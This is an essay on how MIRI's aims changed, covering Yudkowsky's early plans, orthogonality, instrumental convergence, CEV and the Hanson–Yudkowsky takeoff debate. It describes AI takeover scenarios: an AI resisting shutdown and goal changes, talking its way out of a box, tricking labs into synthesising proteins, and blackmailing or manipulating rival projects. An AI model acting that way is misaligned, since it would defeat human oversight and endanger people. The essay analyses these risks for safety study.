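# Why MIRI set out to prepare for the first superhuman AI, and how that aim changed as AI safety became an academic field

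## The founding of MIRI and the idea of a superhuman threshold, 2000–2005

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that a machine far smarter than people could pose to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. According to the history on its website, MIRI's original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. On the same page, MIRI now calls for AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem of making such an AI safe.

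Yudkowsky was twenty when MIRI was founded with initial funding from Brian Atkins. He had been writing online about superhuman machines since 1996. The science journalist John Horgan introduces him as a self-taught researcher who never attended college in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Many people know him better through LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of essays he wrote later in the decade. Much of the argument about AI risk has taken place there.

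### The idea of a threshold

In 2000, an AI program typically did one job, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. A superhuman AI, or superintelligence, outperforms the best humans at nearly all of that work.

The gap between human-level and superhuman AI may be short, because designing AI is itself intellectual work. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual tasks would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Whether it happens depends on how much a gain in the designer's ability improves the next design. If a one per cent gain produces an improvement of more than one per cent, the gains grow from round to round; if it produces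 less, they shrink and improvement tapers off. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI the takeoff, which is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years.

The word "Singularity" in MIRI's original name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used it for the arrival of minds greater than ours. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). MIRI adopted both the idea and its imagery. In a statement that the blogger Nicolas Nova copied into *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004), the institute said that intelligence has had an upper limit since the human species arose, and that technology will soon let humanity pass it. The institute added that our model of the future fails beyond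 that limit, as our physics fails at the centre of a black hole.

MIRI's statement allowed for enhanced brains and brain-computer links as well as AI. Yudkowsky focused on AI, specifically on what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again. Its builders would only have to write a program good enough at improving its own code, rather than write a superhuman mind themselves.

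### Build it fast

Yudkowsky (1999) described how to reach the Singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The plan was a race against nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that AI was the best way to get past that danger. He defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system.

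Yudkowsky's plan was surprisingly commercial. Volunteers would write an open-source core for AI programs, as volunteers had written the operating system Linux. Companies would adopt it to help programmers find bugs, and an industry would form around it because cheaper software was worth a great deal of money. The model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to circuit design. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. Finally, a nonprofit institute would rent supercomputers and run what he called the Last Program. He saw governments mainly as an obstacle. He wanted to oppose or evade attempts to regulate AI, and thought the project might have to move to Australia or China.

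Within months of MIRI's founding, Yudkowsky declared much of the plan obsolete. In a note added to it, he wrote that better ideas about seed AI might make an AI industry unnecessary and that MIRI no longer intended to work in the open. Instead of an effort "distributed across the shoulders of a planet", a small private research team would design the seed AI in three stages.

The plan set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, to finish before nanotechnology arrived. Yudkowsky said that these were not the most likely dates. He gave his forecast in the mailing-list thread *Re: Posthuman Politics*, archived under October 2001. It was a curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020, assuming no nuclear war and a world with MIRI in it. Another post in the thread put 90% of the probability between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organized a drive towards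 the goal.

No self-improving AI passed the human level in the years where Yudkowsky had put most of the probability. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, lists his expectation of AGI before 2010 among several reasons not to defer to him. That is a little harsh, since Yudkowsky put much of the probability after 2010, but his wider range of dates was wrong too. On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The request seems fair for his views on morality, which he did reverse, but less so for judging how well he estimates dates.

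### Why speed looked safe

MIRI's founders raced to build a superhuman AI with no plan for what its goals would be. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, explains that they thought greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality.

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls how he came to believe that more intelligence should bring more morality. As a teenager, he had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, so when someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, it seemed to him like denial. He reasoned that morality requires intelligence, since a chimpanzee couldn't understand the Prisoner's Dilemma (the standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal), and that greater intelligence should therefore make someone more moral.

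By 1997 he had an argument that was meant to be inescapable, which Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. The expected value of any action *a* is then

*p* × (value of *a* if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and one may reason as if life certainly has a meaning. Humans have argued for 2,500 years about what that meaning is, but a superintelligence could find out. Anyone who warned that it might exterminate humanity was therefore saying either that extermination was right or that nothing was right, and neither gave grounds for objecting.

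The algebra is valid, but it would work equally well with 100 in place of 0, which might have warned Yudkowsky of a problem. He had treated "right" as a force that any sufficiently clever mind would feel and obey, and he mistakenly assigned a value of zero to a world without that force. People in such a world could still want very much to stay alive. The formula therefore leaves out the case in which the machine is dangerous.

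Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, pointed out in a mailing-list message that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that a being can recognize the good without acting on it. He concluded that builders should give a superintelligence strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. In a reply on 6 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that builders should program the AI to look for correct answers, and that guaranteeing its kindness to humans would be immoral.

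In 1998 Yudkowsky challenged Bostrom to define "human". He wrote that if the definition were slightly too rigid, the machine would keep people alive for aeons, screaming, unable to change themselves or relieve their boredom. Errors in the initial values would either cancel out or build up, and nobody could say which. His later view of the dangers of misstated goals included nearly all of these points, but in 1998 he took them as a reason to leave goals out of the machine.

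### The change of mind, 2000–2003

The main evidence for what happened next is a series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote in September 2008, which need to be read with some caution because they describe his own conversion. He admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and one commenter remembered the main change as coming about a year earlier than he did. The 1998 message and a 2004 paper do confirm his views at the start and end of this change, and those views differ as much as he says.

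According to Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him sometime in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, presumably felt that way. Such people would have a reason to oppose his project and support another. So he started to work out a fallback morality to write into the AI in case superintelligences did not generate motives from pure logic. He thought he was fixing a small flaw in a sound theory, but the work made him consider for the first time how to specify a morality in a program without relying on the machine to discover for itself what was right.

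The patch grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work published that June. *Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers systems at that level and every level above it, which makes the problem hard because a method that works only while the AI is fairly stupid, or only while it believes something false, will fail once the AI improves. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can contain such a system by force. In 2002 he tested a version of this assumption in a game where he played an AI locked in a box and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. In the first two games, in March and July, the gatekeeper let him out. Two games with volunteers prove little about real containment, but they do count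 against the idea that a human guard is obviously enough.

The book already contains the kind of disaster scenario that later became standard. A skeptic imagines an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky was hopeful. He replied that the story frightens us because we all recognize the behaviour as unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgement we use to recognize it might need no crude safety rules. He had not yet settled whether understanding that judgement would make the AI care.

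The book had not changed MIRI's plans either. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But Yudkowsky says in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2001 he still saw friendliness as a contingency plan for an unlikely case. He repeated the old arguments against restricting technology and meant to start coding as soon as there was money.

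In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recounts that a plot device finally led him to abandon the old view. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different processes that both produce intricate designs. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen with no mind behind it. He saw that all three confine the future to a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process, and intelligence was one kind.

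Seen this way, a planning machine has two parts. One is a model *P* of what follows from each action. The other is a utility function *U*, a score for each outcome. The machine picks the action *a* for which

Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × *U*(outcome)

is largest. Everything we would call intelligence goes into *P* and into the search for a good *a*. One can improve both without limit and *U* stays as it was. A cleverer machine is better at reaching the outcomes it scores highly, whatever they are, and no amount of cleverness tells it to score them differently. This is the claim that later writers call the orthogonality thesis.

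He then reexamined his 1997 design. He concluded that, to the extent it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have killed humanity for no purpose by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

That odd picture contains the second half of the argument, now called instrumental convergence. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any *U*, so a machine with almost any goal has a reason to gather them, including those that people are using. In the version that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, an AI that wants paperclips does not hate you, "but you're made out of atoms" that it can use for something else. The machine also has a reason to avoid being switched off, which usually lowers its expected score, and to resist correction. It evaluates a proposed change to its goals by its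 current goals, and a future self with different goals will nearly always score worse on those. Its makers may therefore not get a second try.

Caplan, who disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusions, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". A commenter named Roko made a sharper objection under the 2008 essay. He accepted that perfect maximizers of a utility function would protect it, but said that many minds are not maximizers and that he had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become maximizers. Yudkowsky granted that humans are not maximizers but thought the insight still held. He and Roko both seem to have been right, but about different claims.

 

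Abandoning "build it fast" requires only the weak claim that a very clever machine can have goals that are terrible for us. The claim that most of the machines people might actually build would have such goals is much stronger, and it depends on how builders instil goals in practice, which nobody could test in 2002.

The weak claim was enough for Yudkowsky. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he understood in late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." The standard reply in the field was that whoever delays for safety will lose to someone who doesn't. He had used this reply himself, but now thought it ignored the possibility that one's own project would be the one to kill people. Being the best available team would not prevent that if the team's design was also fatal. He wrote that the only rule that would have saved him in his earlier ignorance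 was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

This left MIRI with a harder problem and very few people to work on it. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for AI. That April, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. The subject was personal, since he had just spent six years skillfully defending a mistake. According to the *Timeline*, Tyler Emerson joined as director in March 2004, and the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Yudkowsky published his writing on rationality as blog posts starting in 2006, many of them on Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong grew out of them in 2009.

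### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave MIRI's first full answer to the question of what goal an AI's builders should give it. Yudkowsky insisted that a harder problem was to design a goal that meant what its designer thought it meant. For example, an AI that people had trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared arguing about what a Friendly AI should do before solving this problem to planning the victory party before the revolution.

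The proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his volition, or what he would choose if he knew the facts. Under the proposal, an AI should work out and act on humankind's volition, which the paper defines in part as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster".

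Knowing more covers cases like the box. Thinking faster covers cases where, with another week to think, you would have found a plan you preferred. The AI should also extrapolate people as the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself would repudiate, helping Fred does not include killing Steve. The AI should imagine people growing up together, since nobody forms values in isolation. It should act only where the results agree, and it should leave open the future choices that humanity still has.

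Agreement depended on how strong and clear preferences were, as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also made it easier to block an action than to require one. For example, if our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot follow, he thought that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the young AI was to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could hold such a system by force, so its goals had to include stopping in this way.

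There may be no shared set of wishes to find. One reader of the 2008 essays asked whose views would count, those of luddites or technophiles, capitalists or communists. Another answered that people whose visions of the future clash today might still agree if they knew more. That may be right, but it is an assumption about human psychology, and the paper gives no way to check it in advance. Yudkowsky called his own measures of disagreement and uncertainty ad hoc and expected to replace them.

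The proposal also assumes an extraordinarily capable machine. The AI might start from a complete readout of a person's brain state. It would have to predict how that person would change over years of learning and argument, and do the same for some six billion people at once, including their effects on one another. Then it would have to act on the result, steering humanity away from some futures and, with more consensus, into others. This requires a system that understands people better than they understand themselves and that no government, company or rival AI can overrule, not an assistant that answers questions. Yudkowsky also wrote that the project had to finish "before anyone else throws something together" that could improve itself without any such goal. He noted that cheaper computing power would help careless builders but not careful ones.

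### One system, built by one project

Yudkowsky's reversal changed his view of what the first superhuman AI would be like, but not of its historical importance. In his 2000 plan, it would rescue everyone from nanotechnological war. By 2004, he thought it would rescue or destroy everyone, depending on the goal its builders had given it. In both versions, the outcome depended on a single team, and later superhuman AIs mattered little.

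People who disagreed with Yudkowsky about strategy often shared his view that the first superhuman AI would matter most. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told him in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a small group attempting the hardest version of the problem would probably not finish first. Legg advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because "that's likely to be the one that matters".

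The premise depends on two conditions. First, self-improvement has to be quick. *Creating Friendly AI* gave some reasons to expect this, namely that an AI could rewrite itself, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch far faster than neurons fire. Second, the leading project's rivals have to be too far behind to catch up or copy it in time. The early documents contain much less about the second condition, and Yudkowsky argued for it more fully only in the following years, under the name "first-mover effect".

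## Why the first superhuman AI was expected to decide the outcome, 2006–2013

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued for a first-mover effect, meaning that the future of intelligent life from Earth would depend mainly on what the first mind to pass some critical level of intelligence was like. The chapter was published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, but one critic, Bill Hibbard, had responded to a draft by 2006.

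### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. There is a threshold of ability past which an AI's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement.
2. Past that threshold its ability grows fast, compared with the time that rivals and governments need to react.
3. The growth happens inside one project, and other projects cannot copy it in time.
4. The winning AI can then stop its rivals, and can either destroy humanity or protect it.
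5. Its goals stay the same from then on, because nobody else can change them and the AI does not want to.

The conclusion is that the goals of the first AI past the threshold decide humanity's future.

The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. An AI that can overcome all opposition, and whose goals nobody can change, will decide the future no matter how it became that powerful. The other premises (the threshold, the fast growth and the single project) explain how an AI could get into that position. Bostrom later called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence*.

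Yudkowsky wrote that the first-mover effect requires the first AI past the threshold to be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to keep humanity safe from hostile AIs if it is friendly. He gave three examples, only one of which depends on a sudden burst of self-improvement. In that one, an AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, while other projects are too few and too far behind to respond. In another, two AIs are nearly level. One works out how proteins fold three days before the other, has working nanotechnology six hours before the other, and uses those six hours to disable its rival's research. In the last, an AI takes over the computing power of the Internet, keeps it from other AIs, and then holds back competing projects through economic domination, blackmail or manipulation. Disproving the intelligence explosion would therefore make the first-mover effect less likely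 but would not rule it out.

The argument depends more on two other assumptions. If growth is fast but thousands of firms share it, no AI gets far ahead, and the future depends on how the whole population of AIs turns out. If one project does get far ahead but people can still correct its AI, a mistake in the first version need not be permanent.

The premise about goals rests on Yudkowsky's reasoning, which he had reached by 2003, that a machine evaluates any change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They added that the AI must be able to predict correctly how its changes will affect it. An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes in a row, and a single bad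 one could accidentally alter its goals. Its builders would then no longer determine the outcome, though the first AI still would.

### Why growth might be sudden

Yudkowsky took his picture of a threshold from the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split more atoms, and *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. The physicists added material layer by layer, and Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. When they pulled the last control rod out far enough, *k* reached 1.0006 and, without any sudden large addition of uranium, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down.

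The same arithmetic applies to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to *k* more on average, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on. With *k* = 0.9994, progress stops after about 1,667 improvements, while with *k* = 1.0006 the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky also used the pile to argue that it was a mistake to expect a finished AI to develop slowly because AI research was slow. The physicists took years to build the pile, but once it worked, it changed on the timescale of nuclear reactions. Even the two-minute doubling was slow for a nuclear reaction, because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge seconds late. A pile that reached the same *k* without them would have doubled every tenth of a second.

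The reactor shows that steady effort can produce an abrupt change, but it gives no value of *k* for AI. Yudkowsky later wrote that he did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. Improvements also differ from neutrons because researchers usually find the easy ones first. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that diminishing returns might slow an intelligence explosion. They expected it to be fast anyway, partly because they thought a lack of good software was holding AI back. By the time someone wrote that software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed.

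Yudkowsky drew his evidence about minds from human evolution. Natural selection had put more or less steady pressure on our ancestors for millions of years, and human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. He also thought that people misjudge the scale of intelligence, treating a village idiot and Einstein as its two ends when they are close together among all possible minds. An AI could therefore look stupid for decades, then cross the small gap between them in a short time.

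Yudkowsky calculated that physics would allow a brain a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Such a mind would still need a way to affect the world, and here he relied on imagination. It might solve protein folding, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and trick or pay someone to mix the results. The proteins would form a crude machine that could build better machines. All this might take a week. Yudkowsky said that this was just a scenario he had thought of, and that a smarter mind would find a better one. An objection to one step therefore doesn't refute his claim, but this also makes the claim very hard to test.

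### What a lead is worth

A simple calculation shows why the speed of growth matters so much. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is ahead by a fixed time. If capability doubles at regular intervals, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

With a six-month lead, the leader is about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, 64 times (2^6) if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times (2^26) if it doubles every week.

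The formula assumes that the leader's growth speeds up before the follower's. Suppose both projects double in capability every year until they reach a threshold, and every week after that. A leader six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as the follower when it crosses the threshold, and it doubles 26 times before the follower crosses. But if growth speeds up for both at once, say because a supplier sells them both better tools, the ratio stays at 1.4 however fast they grow. Copying also keeps the ratio small. If the follower can reproduce each advance a week after the leader makes it, the six-month lead shrinks to one week, and even with weekly doubling the ratio is only 2.

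An intelligence explosion might also be faster than exponential, because each gain speeds up the next. The simplest such equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *I*²,

where *I* is capability and *t* is time. A project that starts at *I*₀ then has capability *I*₀ ÷ (1 − *I*₀*t*). Let the leader start at 1 and the follower at 0.9:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
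| 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 112 |

For most of the race the two projects look evenly matched. Then the leader pulls far ahead, although neither has a secret and both follow the same equation. The equation would make the leader's capability infinite at time 1, which is impossible, so it must break down before then. How far apart the projects end up depends on when it breaks down and on what "capability" lets a project do, since 67 million times the computing power may not bring anything like 67 million times the ability to win a conflict.

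### Everyone, a majority or one group

Yudkowsky's chapter divides plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in a large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a specific task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable and that majoritarian ones took decades of work and some luck. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard too, but he considered it far easier than changing global politics.

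Which kind of strategy can work depends on what AIs are able to do:

| What AIs can do | Who has to succeed |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off a few hostile ones | Most AI builders |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe, and one Friendly AI, helped by human institutions, can hold off any number of hostile ones | One group, at some point |
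| The first AI past the threshold can destroy humanity or protect it | One group, before anyone else passes the threshold |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite all Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more | Everyone, every time |

He compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, and was glad that this case seemed unlikely. In the first case, the world could handle AI roughly as it handles other technologies. Researchers would copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to publish their safety methods or penalize them for causing damage.

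Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, so he planned for the third case and concluded that "the first AI must be Friendly". One group could in principle do this alone, but it would have to succeed on its first try and before any less careful group built a superhuman AI.

He had another reason to plan for sudden growth. He expected an AI that would stay friendly through an intelligence explosion to stay friendly in gentler conditions too, just as a bridge that can carry trucks can also carry cars. If no sharp jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the earlier work would still help. This is sensible as engineering, but it doesn't account for the work left undone if growth is gradual. People designing a single all-powerful AI would have less time for the laws, standards and shared methods that a world of many AIs would need.

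Yudkowsky had little hope for restrictions in either case. Governments can partly manage nuclear proliferation by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials of AI were already in people's watches and dishwashers. He would not have argued for limiting supercomputers in AI research, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He would not have put much effort into opposing such limits either, because he did not expect the careful builders to need supercomputers.

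### Hanson's case for many projects

The most thorough early challenge came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued in June 2008 and again from November to December. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence.

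Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed mainly about how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

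Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite a long head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century, the team did not come to dominate any industry, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights that build up among many makers and users.

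The story rested on a theory of economic growth. Hanson saw long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the pattern held, another jump was due within a century or so, after which the world economy would double every week to every month, as fast as in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios. By the lead formula, a project would be unbeatable if it alone grew at this rate for six months. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mostly about whether such growth would be confined to a single project.

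Hanson listed what makes winners pull away from losers. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when rivals can see and copy each other's work, when they share standards, and when they buy from each other, so that one firm's gain is also its suppliers' gain. The first farmers and the first industrial nations did well, but Hanson thought they left others less far behind than the first humans did, mainly because their ideas spread to others. He expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, since a better computer mouse hardly changes the brain of the person who designs the next one.

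### Brains and recursion

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would remove a limit on earlier progress, because the designer would improve along with its products. In both evolution and human history, the designer had stayed nearly constant. Evolution built ever more complicated animals, but with a few exceptions, such as sex, the animals did not change how evolution works. Humans built up science and technology with brains much like those of the first farmers.

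Yudkowsky offered a loose mathematical analogy. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, the distance grows in a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky wanted to take the historical curve of design work and feed its output back into its input in the same way. He thought any reasonable curve fitted to the past would then be either flat or explosive, and that only a narrow range of curves would give a smooth rise. He did not fit any such curve in the debate.

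Hanson objected that this was a new, untested theory of growth, and tried to test it. If changes in the designer matter most, the biggest accelerations should come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. But Hanson found that the jumps for humans, farming and industry were about the same size. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. He also did not think that scientific thinking had caused the industrial revolution, since it had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

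Yudkowsky replied that population and output, which Hanson was measuring, are poor guides to how fast design is improving. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunted 20% better but used 10% more energy would replace the old kind, and there would be fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky's theory did not connect to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect it to. Yudkowsky said he needed only rough answers to easy questions, and admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view should yield numbers.

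Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange. The wolves are a fair reason to distrust Hanson's measure, but Yudkowsky offered no alternative, so nobody could check whether the question was easy. Hanson's own theory was also weak, because it rested on about four events and did not explain what caused them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the speed of technological progress depends partly on how fast engineers think, so a trend that human engineers produced may not continue once machines that think a million times faster replace them. Hanson himself put the chance that his series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

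### Chimpanzees, trade and theft

The most useful part of the debate was a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote, set before human civilization, in which a sceptic refuses to believe that one species will far surpass the others. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. He adds that, by the law of comparative advantage, even a partner who is worse at everything is worth trading with. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give in return would be worth.

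Hanson agreed about the apes but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that chimpanzees could not copy what made humans successful because useful genes rarely cross between species, whereas human societies have copied each other despite different languages and cultures. In his view, Yudkowsky needed to explain what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs did trade improvements, people could not install a better brain algorithm in their own heads.

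That answer gives a reason to think that AIs as a group could leave humans behind, but not that one AI would leave the other AIs behind. In reply, Hanson asked again why innovations would not spread, and why an unfriendly AI would fight when it could trade.

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper, responded to the question about trade. Hanson expected the first machine intelligences to be emulations, which are scanned human brains running as software. Owners could copy them freely, so emulations' wages would fall close to the cost of their hardware. Whenever someone trained a better worker, millions of copies of the old one would lose their jobs and be unable to pay to keep running. Shulman asked whether they would accept deletion peacefully. If not, they might seize their owners' wealth. If so, their owners must have almost total control over them, and someone with such an obedient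 workforce could use it to take over the world.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side would gain more from trade than from theft, so Hanson's picture also depends on property rights surviving. Shulman's argument is strong here, but it describes how a world of many competing projects could end up under one ruler, which need not be whoever built the first superhuman mind.

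### How large are the missing insights?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, this time in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said the shift probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

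In his post, Hanson narrowed the disagreement to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking were, which he now thought was the key issue. If a few large insights remained and only a redesigned mind could use them, a team that found one could build an AI that found the next before all the other teams put together, and so on, until it learned more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. The speed of silicon would not give one team such a lead, because every team would have it.

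Yudkowsky's evidence for large insights came mostly from human minds. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that some general feature of the brain affects them all. Human reasoning has many known flaws that a better design might avoid. Chimpanzees cannot do science. Hanson had a less dramatic explanation for each of these observations. General ability might reflect brain chemistry, or clever people having children with each other. Many biases may be side effects of a brain that works quickly with few resources. In his view, humans outdo chimpanzees because language and free hands let them accumulate culture, which brings only small benefits until there is enough of it.

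Hanson argued from the study of innovation that most of its value comes from many small steps. Older AI researchers had also told him that new designs were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also cited Eurisko, the program on which Yudkowsky had modelled his plan in 2000. Its author, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from it that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and that a system learns faster the more it already knows. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge store of everyday facts, though Hanson conceded that it still did not learn fast.

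A commenter found a gap in this argument. Even if every insight is small, the first AI better than the best human researcher might produce ten or a hundred times as many each week. Its lead could then grow without any large discovery. This seems right if the other teams cannot build a similar AI or read the first one's results for some time, so secrecy matters more than Hanson thought and the size of insights less.

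### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a MIRI technical report, is mainly about how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. The AI might buy more computers, build faster ones or find better algorithms, then use the extra thinking to do the same again. He returned to the reactor's *k* and described three possible worlds.

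In an intelligence fizzle, *k* is less than 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing to get steady gains, so an amount of work *w* might bring an improvement of only log(*w*). With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would bring an improvement of 6, and adding that 6 to the work would raise the improvement only to 6.0000026. Even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish little, because von Neumann's generation had already made the easier discoveries. Humans would still do most skilled work because they would be cheaper.

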